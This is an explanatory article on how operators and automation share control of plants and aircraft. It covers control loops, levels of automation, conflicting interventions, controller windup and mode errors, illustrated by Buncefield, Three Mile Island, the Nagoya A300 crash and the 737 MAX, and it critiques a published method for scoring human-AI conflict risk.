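# Human-AI interaction failures in control rooms: conflicting interventions and unclear authority

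## Who can act on a plant from its control room

A control room is a place from which people watch and direct a technical process that they could not run by hand at the equipment, usually because it is too spread out or too dangerous to stand near. Power grids, nuclear reactors, refineries, railways and airspace all have them. Operators are the people who supervise the process and may act on it. They share the work with automation, which means any technical system that acts on the process without a new human command for each action. Automation includes a float valve that closes when a cistern is full, and also a program built on a language model that changes a plant's settings to meet a goal.

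Operators and automatic systems usually share control of a plant without trouble. Sharing fails when both act on the same process at about the same time (dual intervention), when automation behaves in a way its operator did not expect, or when nobody has settled whose decision takes priority. These failures are easier to understand once it is clear which people and systems can act on the plant.

### One loop around a tank

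Take a tank that feeds a chemical reactor. Liquid leaves at whatever rate the reactor draws it, and a valve on the inlet pipe has to let in the same amount over time, or the tank runs dry or overflows. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small computer that holds a target value, the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 60 per cent full and the reading is 57. The controller subtracts one from the other and gets an error of 3 points. In the simplest kind of controller the next step is one line of arithmetic:

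valve opening = usual opening + gain × (setpoint − level)

With a usual opening of 40 per cent and a gain of 2, the command is 46 per cent. The controller sends this to the actuator, the device that changes the process, which here is the motorised valve. More liquid flows in, the level rises to 58, and on the next round the controller reduces the opening to 44 per cent.

Under this rule, if the reactor permanently draws more and the valve must stay at 46 per cent to keep up, the level settles at 57 and never returns to 60. Most industrial controllers therefore add a second term that grows for as long as the error lasts, which removes the error. This term causes a different problem, known as windup, when something other than the controller is holding the valve.

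NIST, the US standards institute, describes the same chain of sensor, controller, actuator and process for every industry covered in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology (computers that act on physical equipment). It calls this a closed loop because the output affects the input. In an open loop the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the result, and in manual mode people control it entirely. Loops can also be nested, so the level controller may send a setpoint to a second controller that regulates the flow in the pipe, instead of adjusting the valve directly. The cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

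An operator can usually switch a controller between automatic and manual modes. The mode determines both what the automation does and what a command means. On a panel with one entry field for both modes, typing "60" in automatic sets the target tank level to 60 per cent. In manual, it opens the valve to 60 per cent, and the valve stays there even if the tank level changes.

### Who else acts on the tank

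A supervisory computer often sits above the individual controllers. In a distributed control system, the usual arrangement in refineries and power stations, this computer sends setpoints to the controllers and collects their data. An optimiser running at this level might lower the tank's setpoint overnight to make room for a delivery. The controller, not the optimiser, then moves the valve to reach the new setpoint, and an operator who looks only at the valve has no obvious way to tell why it moved.

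Grids, pipelines and railways use a looser arrangement called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which a control centre polls distant sites and sends them commands. NIST gives polling intervals of 5 and 60 seconds as examples, so an operator's data on a remote site can be a minute old. These systems may also act on the data they collect. For example, a railway's system can order a train to stop before it enters a flooded section.

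In research on human operators, "supervisory control" also means the operator's own job of setting goals, watching while a computer closes the control loop, and stepping in when something looks wrong. An operator may therefore be supervising a supervisory computer, which makes the shared term confusing.

Protection systems trip or isolate equipment when a measured value passes a limit. On the tank, a separate switch near the top might close the inlet valve at 95 per cent, whatever the controller or the operator has commanded. On a grid, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker. NIST notes that most such devices have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre, so the operator learns of the action afterwards. An alarm alerts the operator that a value has passed a limit and that somebody needs to respond, but it does not operate any equipment.

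Field staff can also act on the plant. A technician can turn a handwheel, open a bypass pipe or put a safety switch into its test position, and the control room screen may not show any of these changes.

The newest participant in the control room is the AI agent, a system built on a learned model that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with the tools or commands it has been given. "AI" here covers two different kinds of system. A learned controller is a numerical rule that engineers have trained on plant data or in a simulator. It repeatedly takes in measurements and outputs a setpoint or a valve position. Its possible outputs are known in advance, even if the reasons for a particular output are unclear. A language-model agent takes in text such as instructions, procedures and alarm logs, and issues commands through software tools. It can put together a sequence of steps that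 no engineer listed. Some industrial sites already let learned controllers act on their equipment.

Legal definitions do not draw this line. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that both a 2023 British government white paper and the EU's AI Act define AI by its autonomy and adaptiveness. The tank's one-line controller is quite autonomous, because it acts all day without a human command, but it is not adaptive, because it never learns. Autonomy matters more in deciding who moves the valve, and control rooms have had autonomous controllers for decades. Learning mostly makes a controller's behaviour harder for an operator to predict.

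### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

When many actors can affect one tank, asking who is in charge can mean asking who has ability, authority, control or responsibility. Ability is having the means, time and information to notice what is happening, choose a suitable action and carry it out. Authority is the right to start, change, stop or overrule an action. Authority over a valve includes both the right to move it and the separate right to decide who moves it, for instance by switching the controller to manual. Control is the influence an actor is actually exerting on the process. Responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates these four ideas to one another for systems that combine people and AI, and adds autonomy and accountability.

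A sound design gives people authority only over what they are able to handle, and holds them responsible only for what they had the authority to change.

The oil depot at Buncefield, north-west of London, shows how widely the four can diverge even without AI. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major accident hazards in Britain, sets out the causes. On the night of 10 December 2005, a six-million-litre tank was filling with petrol. At 03:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the petrol rose. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound. An independent switch above them should have closed the incoming valves, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from the roof vents. The vapour exploded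 just after 06:00, injuring more than forty people.

From the start, the operators could view only one tank fully at a time, and they had no independent flow reading for two of the three pipelines feeding the site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of those two pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. If all of that flow went into one tank of about 6,000 cubic metres, the increase would cut the filling time from about eleven hours to under seven.

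The operators' authority was also uneven. They ran one pipeline themselves, while people elsewhere ran the other two. To stop those two in an emergency, somebody had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, unless the independent switch stopped them. The operators' screen showed a red "stop" button for closing the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several operators did not know that. The COMAH Competent Authority also found that everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings. This access seems to have played no part in the accident, but few people would have granted it deliberately.

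From 03:05 until the tank overflowed, neither a person nor a machine was controlling its level. The operators were used to relying on the alarms, which depended on a stuck gauge. This kind of control deficit arises whenever each party leaves the job to the other. The opposite is a control surplus, in which the operator and the automation both act as the controller and may, for example, correct the same error twice.

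Arguments about authority usually start with responsibility. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and many rules for automated systems add that the human must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether this rule is right depends on the context, because human abilities are limited and authority is tied to responsibility. The tank's high-level switch is a fair example in their favor. If the operator could cancel it at will, it would protect against a faulty controller but not a mistaken operator. However, a switch that nobody can cancel will also act on a false reading, and the operator will have to deal with the result.

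### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for how much of a task a machine has taken over comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gives the scale in ten steps. The right-hand column below applies them to choosing a tank for an incoming delivery.

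| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a tank for a delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator reads the gauges, chooses a tank and opens its valve |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists every tank |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen lists the three with most room |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends Tank 4 |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | The operator presses "accept" and the valve opens |
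| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The valve opens in 60 seconds unless the operator cancels |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the human | The valve opens and a message appears |
| 8 | Acts, and informs only if asked | The operator finds the change by querying the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if it decides to | A message appears only if the software rates the change as important |
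| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The valve opens, with no message and no way to object |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for authority. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the valve stays closed at level 5 but opens at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator is told, and the scale doesn't specify whether the operator can still stop an action once it has begun. A high level of automation doesn't require sophisticated technology. A switch that closes a valve when the liquid in a tank rises too high, then sounds a horn, is at level 7, while an elaborate AI system that only makes recommendations is at level 4.

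Sheridan himself shortened the list to nine levels in *Automation as alien* (2014), leaving out the one at which the computer decides whether to inform anyone. He wrote that decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were then appearing at air traffic controllers' workstations. He also called for a clear policy on who has authority and responsibility as automation spreads, because switching it off and taking over by hand can take more time than designers expect.

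A single number for the level of automation also doesn't show which part of the job the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A tank gauge gathers information when it sends a reading to the screen. Analysis might mean working out when the tank will be full, or noticing that the level has stayed flat while fuel is still arriving. (Later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could raise an alarm for this.) An optimiser may decide which tank to fill next, and a motor can open the valve on command. Buncefield had automated information gathering heavily and analysis hardly at all, and its operators had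 to make decisions using a reading that was no longer correct.

The National Research Council tied the appropriate level of automation to uncertainty and risk. Software that passes an aircraft from one controller to the next has predictable results. An instruction sent straight to the aircraft is less predictable because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply, so the Council wanted lower levels of automated decision for tasks of that sort. In a plant, this would favour letting software log readings and adjust a liquid level within narrow limits long before letting it restart a reactor.

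The stages also help assess the phrase "human in the loop", which Wilson and colleagues criticise as a reassurance with little content. They separate an information loop, which keeps a person informed, from a control loop, which carries instructions back to the actuators. Their main target is decision software in offices and public services, where they think the phrase misleads because no return path exists. Control rooms do have a return path, so the phrase can at least be tested there. The test is whether the operator's command reaches the valve in time to matter, and the red button at Buncefield would have failed it.

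### Evidence from aircraft and ships

Much of what researchers know about these problems comes from flight decks and ships' bridges, where investigators can often reconstruct from recordings what each person and device did, second by second, and publish the results. The equipment also works on the same principles as a plant's. In the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines jet at San Francisco, which Sheridan discusses, the automatic throttle had entered a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed, and none of the three pilots noticed. Plant operators can similarly fail to notice that a level controller has been left in manual and is no longer controlling the level. Crews can steer many ships from more than one station, which directly raises the question of which station has command.

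Pilots sit inside the aircraft they control and can feel it move, while control room operators depend on their screens and on colleagues in the field. A crew manages one aircraft, but an operator may be responsible for hundreds of control loops. The timescales also differ, since a tank may take hours to overflow and a relay on a grid acts faster than anyone can read an alarm. Chemical plant operators can often shut the process down to give themselves time to think, which an aircraft crew cannot do. Power grid operators are closer to pilots in this respect, because they have to keep the grid running while they work out what has gone wrong.

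## How an operator's and a machine's commands collide

### Forms of dual intervention

An operator and an automatic system can interfere with each other in four main ways. They may send opposing commands to the same actuator, as when a level controller opens a tank's inlet valve while the operator closes it. They may both make the same correction, so the process receives it twice. One may undo the other's action and the other may then repeat it, so the valve moves back and forth. Or they may use different actuators that affect the same variable. If the controller opens the inlet while the operator opens a drain, the level hardly changes even though liquid is flowing rapidly through the tank.

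*Airbus 300B4-622R*, an accident study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes a related case in which a pilot and an automatic system gave opposite commands to the same actuator. As a Boeing 747 was landing in Tahiti in September 1993, its automatic flight system began a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The pilot meant to land and held the thrust levers back by hand. This overrode the system, and the conflict did little harm until one lever slipped from his hand during the landing and moved to full thrust. With one engine driving the aircraft forwards and others in reverse, it veered off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

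A controller can also keep undoing an operator's changes because someone has tampered with its setpoint. *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict* (Wen, 2023), a doctoral thesis on process plants, describes a simulation in which an attacker alters the setpoint of a chemical reactor's controller. The operator tries to restore the old value, but the attacker has locked the setpoint, so the operator adjusts the coolant valve instead. The controller promptly reverses the adjustment. It is working correctly towards a false target, so an operator who looks for a broken valve or a broken controller will find neither.

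Conflicts between different actuators are the hardest to notice because each device carries out its own command and every position indicator is correct. The conflict shows up only in the process that the devices share.

### The same correction made twice

Opposed aims are not necessary for a collision. Suppose the level in a tank is 10 cm too low and both the controller and the operator set about correcting it. Let e(k) be the error after k rounds of correction, with a minus sign for a level below the target. In each round the automation corrects a share gA of the error and the operator a share gH. If both act on the same reading, then

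e(k+1) = (1 − gA − gH) · e(k)

Suppose the operator and the machine each apply a correction 1.2 times the size of the error. If only one of them acts, the error is multiplied by −0.2 each round, and the level settles quickly. If both act, the error is multiplied by −1.4 each round, so it changes sign and grows.

| Round | Error with one of them correcting | Error with both correcting |
|---|---|---|
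| Start | −10 cm | −10 cm |
| 1 | +2 cm | +14 cm |
| 2 | −0.4 cm | −19.6 cm |
| 3 | +0.08 cm | +27.4 cm |

The error shrinks only while gA and gH, the shares of it that the machine and the operator each correct, add up to more than 0 and less than 2. If each corrects the whole error, the shares add up to 2, and a tank that is 10 cm low becomes 10 cm high, then 10 cm low again, indefinitely. Testing each separately would not reveal the problem, because either one alone would bring the tank to the right level.

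The result depends on both parties acting on the same reading. If the operator waits until the controller's correction shows in the level, the two factors multiply instead. Since −0.2 times −0.2 is 0.04, the tank is only 4 mm low after each has acted once. Waiting is difficult when data arrive slowly. If a control centre polls a remote site once a minute, an operator can easily respond to a shortfall that the local controller has already dealt with. Real tanks respond more gradually than in this calculation, and a sensible operator will stop when the level starts to swing, but by then the two have already caused a larger disturbance than the one they were correcting.

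The same reasoning applies when the two parties have different targets. Suppose the controller aims for a level of 60 per cent and the operator aims for 50. If each removes half the gap to their own target in every round, the level settles at 55, which neither chose. From then on, the controller adds 2.5 points each round and the operator removes 2.5, so the level looks steady.

### Windup

Most industrial controllers would not settle at that compromise, because they have an integral term, a stored correction that removes lasting error. This term also changes what happens when an operator keeps pushing the process by hand.

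A controller holds a tank's level at 60 per cent, which normally requires its valve to be 40 per cent open. The operator wants a lower level but, instead of changing the setpoint or switching to manual, enters an adjustment that takes 20 points off the valve opening. The level falls, and the controller's stored correction grows until it has added the 20 points back. The level is then back at 60 per cent and the valve at 40, so nothing seems to have changed, but the controller is now commanding a 60 per cent valve opening, and the operator's adjustment hides the difference.

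A determined operator can go further and hold the level at 50. Suppose the controller's command is 40 per cent, plus twice the error, plus a stored correction that grows each minute by half the error. With an error of 10 points, the stored correction grows by 5 points a minute. To keep the valve at 40 per cent, the operator has to subtract 20 points at first, 25 after one minute and 30 after two. After eight minutes the command reaches 100 per cent and can go no higher, which engineers call saturation. The operator can then hold the level by subtracting a constant 60 points, so the conflict appears to be over.

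In a badly protected controller, however, the stored correction keeps growing. After half an hour it has reached 150 points, and the calculated command is 210 per cent. If the operator now removes the adjustment, the valve opens fully. Suppose the fully open valve raises the level by 3 points a minute, and by proportionally less as it closes. The level passes 60 per cent after about three minutes, but the stored correction takes time to run down, so the valve doesn't start to close until eleven and a half minutes have passed and the level is at 84 per cent. The level peaks at about 90 per cent, far above the setpoint, although the operator wanted it below.

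If the store had stopped growing when the command reached 100, as it does in controllers with anti-windup protection, the peak would have been about 70. The extra 20 points come entirely from the 22 minutes when the operator seemed to be in control.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania reversed a correct automatic action. Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds but still needed cooling, because the radioactive material in the core kept giving off heat. Rising pressure had meanwhile opened a relief valve on top of the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam connected to the reactor's cooling system. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the event, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours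 and 22 minutes.

About two minutes in, the pressure dropped sharply and two emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator overrode this automatic action by stopping one pump and cutting the flow of the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators also began to counteract it through separate equipment, draining water from the system through another pipe.

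The operators did this because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which they took as a sign that the whole system had plenty of water. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, since that makes pressure hard to control and may damage the equipment. But steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the reactor was losing water.

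In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the system's capacity and an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could have replaced three times that much at full flow, but at the reduced flow they replaced less than a third of it. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

The automatic start responded to a correct reading of low pressure, which the operators could also see. But their level gauge read high, which suggested that the system did not need more water. They also took a panel light to mean that the relief valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had lost the electric power that opened it. The drainpipe's temperature could have shown them that the valve was open. One procedure treated 200°F (93°C) as a sign of an open relief valve, and the pipe reached 285°F. But small leaks had often kept the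 pipe close to 200°F, and the operators attributed the higher reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes. A technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45 later said that he had never seen a high pressuriser level together with low pressure.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that equipment failures helped keep the staff from recognising the state of the plant, and that deficient training left them unprepared. More information might not have helped, since they were already discounting several correct readings. The pumps' automatic logic had the advantage of responding only to low pressure, so a rising water level could not stop it from pumping.

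That same narrowness is a weakness whenever the one measured quantity is wrong, so the accident is a poor argument for letting automation always override the operator. It does support making an emergency action harder to cancel than to start, at least until the operator has ruled out the danger that triggered it.

### Nagoya, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the crew and autopilot of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, worked against each other by moving different control surfaces as the aircraft came in to land at Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders.

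| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the go-around lever by mistake at about 1,070 feet, and thrust increases |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode |
| 13–31 | The autopilot turns the stabiliser from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, while the first officer pushes the elevator nose-down |
| 44 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots, and the stabiliser stays where it is |
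| 52 | An automatic protection against stalling adds thrust, which pushes the nose up further |
| 58 | The captain takes over the controls |
| 66 | The captain abandons the landing and applies full thrust, and the aircraft climbs steeply |
| 100 | The aircraft, having stalled, hits the ground |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The stabiliser is the horizontal surface at the tail, and the elevator is the smaller flap hinged to its rear edge. Pushing the control column forward moves the elevator and lowers the nose. In go-around mode, the autopilot was raising the nose to climb. The first officer's push overpowered the autopilot's commands to the elevator, but the autopilot could still turn the stabiliser, which has about three times the elevator's area. At first the effects of the two surfaces cancelled out and the aircraft flew level. The stabiliser kept turning nearly to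 its limit, and by then the elevator could barely hold the nose down.

This is close to what happens in windup. The automation responded to a persistent human push with a growing correction, and because the two balanced, the size of the correction was hidden. At Nagoya it was the automation that stopped pushing, when the first officer disconnected the autopilots. The stabiliser stayed at the angle they had last commanded, and he had to hold the column against it. Two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.

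The cockpit display showed go-around mode throughout, which was the crew's one clear sign of what was happening, and the captain warned the first officer about it more than once. They seem to have tried to leave that mode by selecting landing mode, but the landing-mode button could not cancel a go-around directly. The stabiliser's position was much less visible, because its indicators were on the centre console, outside the pilots' forward view, and were difficult to read in the dark. A sound normally warned of stabiliser movement, but it was designed to stay silent while the autopilot was in command. The first officer felt the load on the column and pressed the trim switch, which normally relieves that load by moving the stabiliser, but engaging the autopilot had disabled the switch.

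The autopilot could not treat the pilot's push on the column as a change of plan. In most modes a push of more than 15 kg would have disconnected it, but in the landing and go-around modes it stayed engaged however hard the pilot pushed. Airbus had designed this override to protect pilots if the autopilot malfunctioned, and the operating manual warned that using it did not stop the stabiliser from moving.

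The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not establish who had engaged the autopilots, or why. It offered three explanations for the captain's repeated instructions to push. He may not have known that the autopilots were on, he may have thought that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around, or he may have believed from flying Boeing 747s that a pilot could overpower an autopilot. The A300's design encouraged that last belief, since pilots could help the autopilot by pushing on the column while the aircraft was lining up with the approach path.

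Neither the crew's plan to land nor the autopilot's go-around was clearly wrong. The crew had every right to land, and the autopilot was correctly carrying out the mode that a pilot had selected. Either plan was safe on its own, but attempting both at once was unsafe. According to the FAA account, the crew could have avoided the accident by disconnecting the autopilot and flying either the landing or the go-around by hand.

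Pilots had pushed against the autopilots of similar Airbus aircraft in 1985, 1989 and 1991, before the China Airlines crash. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, the nose rose to about 88 degrees and the aircraft repeatedly stalled and climbed steeply before the crew recovered. All three crews survived, which may be why the problem did not look urgent. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would make a 15 kg push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "recommended", and China Airlines put it off until the computers next needed repair. The French and American authorities made such a modification compulsory within months of the crash.

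### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the automation overrode the pilots' correct commands. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) briefly describes the crashes, drawing on an investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives. A faulty sensor gave a false value for the angle at which the wing meets the air. This set off an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft into a dive and kept the pilots from pulling up by hand, even though they could see and feel that the nose was going down.

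A rule that the human always overrides the machine would have helped these pilots, but the operators at Three Mile Island were following roughly that rule when they cut back the pumps. A rule that the machine always overrides the human would have helped at Three Mile Island but not these pilots. At Nagoya, either rule would probably have worked, because what mattered was giving one side sole control before the stabiliser had moved far.

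### Can anyone measure a conflict?

Wen presents the 737 MAX as an example of what he calls human-AI conflict, and has tried to quantify the risk. He counts any system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator as AI, so the tank's level controller qualifies. He defines conflict as a difference between the operator and the AI in observation, interpretation or action. One difference often leads to the next, as when a false reading produces a false picture of the plant, which produces the wrong command. A conflict can also begin with the interpretation or the action.

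The distinction is useful for sorting cases. The 737 MAX conflict began with an observation, because the sensor's value was false. At Three Mile Island the operators and the automatic logic had access to the same correct pressure, and the conflict came from how the operators interpreted it. Nagoya fits less well. The crew and the autopilot could have had the same altitude, speed and runway position, and their commands would still have conflicted, because the crew was landing and the autopilot was climbing. The scheme has no variable for a difference in goals, so it records such a case only as a difference in action.

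Wen defines one difference variable for each stage:

observation difference = xA − xH

interpretation difference = yA − yH

action difference = uA − uH

The letter A stands for the AI and H for the human. If the level transmitter reads 57 per cent and the operator reads 60 on a gauge beside the tank, the observation difference is −3. An interpretation is a list of possible diagnoses, each with a probability, such as "leak, 0.8; faulty sensor, 0.2". Actions are commands to the plant's actuators.

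The next step turns each difference into a distance, d. For one measured value this is simply the size of the difference. For several observations or several commands, Wen squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, as one would for the distance between two points on a map. For interpretations he uses cross-entropy, a measure from machine learning of how badly one set of probabilities matches another. He then gives three formulas, in which α and β are numbers that set the shape of a probability curve:

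P = BETA.INV(P, α, β) when d is below a maximum, and P = 1 otherwise

S = e^d − 1

R = P × S

P is the probability of conflict, S its severity and R the risk.

The severity formula is seriously flawed because its result depends on the choice of units. Suppose the two level readings differ by 30 centimetres. The severity is 0.35 if d is measured in metres (d = 0.3), but about ten trillion if it is measured in centimetres (d = 30). Combining several variables makes this worse, since the distance then adds squared metres to squared degrees. Dividing each difference by the normal range of its variable would remove the problem, though somebody would still have to decide how many degrees are as serious as a metre.

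The probability formula cannot be right as printed. It has P on both sides and does not contain d, so it cannot be used to calculate a probability from a distance. The intended formula is almost certainly the one in Wen's thesis of the same year, which collects three journal papers written with Faisal Khan and others. That version has d/dmax, the distance divided by its largest possible value, in place of the first P inside the brackets.

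This repairs the formula, but the result still depends on α and β, which Wen assumes instead of estimating from data. In one worked example he sets α to 20 and β to 1, which amounts to taking the twentieth root of d/dmax. The distance in that example is only about 1/16,000 of the maximum, but the formula gives a conflict probability of 0.62. The resulting risk of 1.52 is three times the threshold for action. If both parameters were 1, the probability would be 0.00006.

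Severity also means something different in each of the three papers. In the first, Wen calculates severity from the probability, so multiplying the two counts the same disagreement twice. The formula ignores whether the tank holds water or petrol. In another paper, severity is the square of a deviation in coolant temperature, and the risk climbs to 425. Wen sets the threshold for action in that paper at half the maximum risk, which cancels out the units. But none of these risk figures can be compared with one another or with a plant's other risks.

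Wen concedes that human observation, interpretation and action are difficult to quantify and that researchers may disagree on how to do so. His simulations avoid this difficulty by replacing the operator with a simple controller. In one, a fault in a vessel that separates oil from gas makes the level transmitter read too high, while a second gauge, which the simulated operator uses, shows the level falling. The automatic controller closes the valve and the simulated operator opens it. The calculated risk rises from 0.09 to 0.77 in 50 seconds. After a little over seven minutes of conflicting commands, the valve breaks, and the vessel overflows 20 seconds later.

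Wen stresses the rapid rise in risk because it would leave an operator little time to respond. But the risk figure only rescales the gap between two readings, one of which Wen made drift. Wen also wrote the broken valve into the scenario, since the equations for the liquid level could not produce it. The simulation illustrates how a valve fight might unfold, but it is not evidence of how often operators get into one or how often valves break as a result.

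The difference in action looks the most practical of the three to monitor, because it doesn't require guessing what the operator is thinking. A control system can log both the controller's command and the operator's adjustment. In the windup example, the gap between the two grows by 5 points a minute while the level and the valve stay still, so an alarm on the gap would sound long before the operator let go. A similar check was possible at Nagoya. The FAA notes that the stabiliser and the elevator stay closely aligned in normal flight, and that a growing angle between them shows that something is wrong. Wen's action difference compares commands to the same actuator, so to catch this it would have to compare the commands' effects on the aircraft instead.

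Once a conflict is detected, it still has to be resolved. *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems* (Wen and Khan, 2024) addresses how to do this. Wen had earlier suggested referring the dispute at once to a person on neither side. Three Mile Island gives this idea some support. Accounts differ on why the operators finally closed a backup valve and stopped the leak at 6:22. One credits a question from an outside engineer on a conference call, and another credits a supervisor arriving for the next shift, though one operator also testified that he and his colleagues had run out of other ideas. A newcomer who has not spent two hours defending a diagnosis may well be quicker to doubt it. At Nagoya, though, the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit in only 18 seconds, too little time for an outsider to understand the problem, let alone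 resolve it.

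## Automation surprise: when the system does what its operator did not expect

The autopilot at Nagoya did what its mode required, while the crew kept pushing against it as though it would give way. Many conflicts between operators and automation start this way, when an operator acts on a mistaken idea of what the machine is doing, without meaning to oppose it.

Researchers call the discovery of such a mistake an automation surprise. The usual source for the term is *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a handbook chapter about airline crews. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, restate its definition as the automatic flight system doing, or failing to do, something that its crew did not expect. Surprise here means a mismatch between new information and expectations. Landman (2017) distinguishes it from startle,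 the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening. A tank level that drifts the wrong way for half an hour can surprise an operator without startling anyone.

### How a surprise develops

Suppose the tank's level controller receives a bad reading for a few seconds. Its designers programmed it to respond by switching to manual and leaving the valve where it is, at 40 per cent. The reading recovers, but the controller stays in manual. On the screen, a small "A" beside the tank has changed to an "M".

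An hour later the operator wants to lower the level from 60 per cent to 50 and types "50" into the entry field. Because the controller is in manual, the entry sets the valve position instead of the target level. The valve opens to 50 per cent, ten points more than is needed to hold the level steady. If a fully open valve raises the level by 3 points a minute, as in the windup example, a valve at 50 per cent raises it by half a point a minute. After twenty minutes the operator expects a level near 50, but it has risen to 70.

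A condition in the plant changed the mode, and the display barely showed it. The operator's next command therefore had an unintended effect, which the operator discovered from what happened in the tank. Woods and Sarter found that pilots, too, generally missed the problem on the displays that reported what the automation was doing. They noticed it when the aircraft flew past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time left to recover.

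According to Woods and Sarter, surprise is most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the operator's mental model of it (a working idea of how it behaves) has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions are present at the tank. The weak feedback is probably the easiest to fix, for instance by having the entry field show "valve to 50%" before the operator confirms the command.

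### Mode errors

Typing "50" was a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a textbook chapter, defines this as carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode when the device is in another. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode, so neither "human error" nor "machine failure" describes it well.

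On some airliners, pilots have used the same display to set either a rate or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same on it as 2.5 degrees. At a landing speed of 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who means to set the angle but sets the rate instead can send the aircraft down about four times as fast as intended.

Experience gives operators only limited protection against automation surprise. One of the simulator studies behind Woods and Sarter's conclusions involved 20 airline pilots, 14 of whom had considerable experience of the aircraft, a Boeing 737-300. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off thrust. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back and lets go, they move forward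 again, so the pilot has to disconnect the automatic throttle. At 64 knots and above, the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know its purpose. Yet some pilots who got the procedure wrong could later describe the autothrottle's modes correctly, so they knew the facts but had not connected them with the task. In Tahiti, a 747 veered off the runway after a pilot held the throttle levers back by hand and one slipped.

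### Mode changes nobody commanded

In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India. A pilot had selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Within that range, selecting a new altitude also changed the automation's mode. The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained speed by descending steeply. The crew discovered this about ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle and prevent the crash.

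This pilot's command changed the mode as a side effect, which is different from typing a number while in the wrong mode. The tank controller changed mode without any command. Memorizing the panel gives little protection against either problem, because the result depends on conditions elsewhere in the system. Engineers can find some of these problems in advance with model checking, which systematically searches the states a system can reach.

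### Compensation that hides a fault

A controller can also surprise its operator while staying in the same mode and working perfectly. Suppose the tank springs a steadily growing leak, so that the valve has to open by one more point every minute to keep up. The controller from the windup example, with its stored correction, keeps the level no more than three points below its setpoint. After an hour the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. About 18 minutes later, the level sets off a low-level alarm at 50 per cent. By then the leak is 78 minutes old and larger than the valve can match.

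The simplest controller, with no stored correction, would have let the level fall to 50 per cent after about half an hour. Although this is worse control, the falling level would have alerted the operator much sooner. An alarm on the valve's position gives a similar warning without the poor control. It would sound after about 40 minutes if set to trigger when the valve is 80 per cent open.

### Failed sensors

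A failed sensor produces a different kind of surprise, because the operator may understand the automation completely and still be misled. The stuck gauge at Buncefield and the faulty sensor in the 737 MAX both caused this kind of surprise. More training on modes would not have helped the operators at Buncefield, who needed a second, independent measurement of the fuel level.

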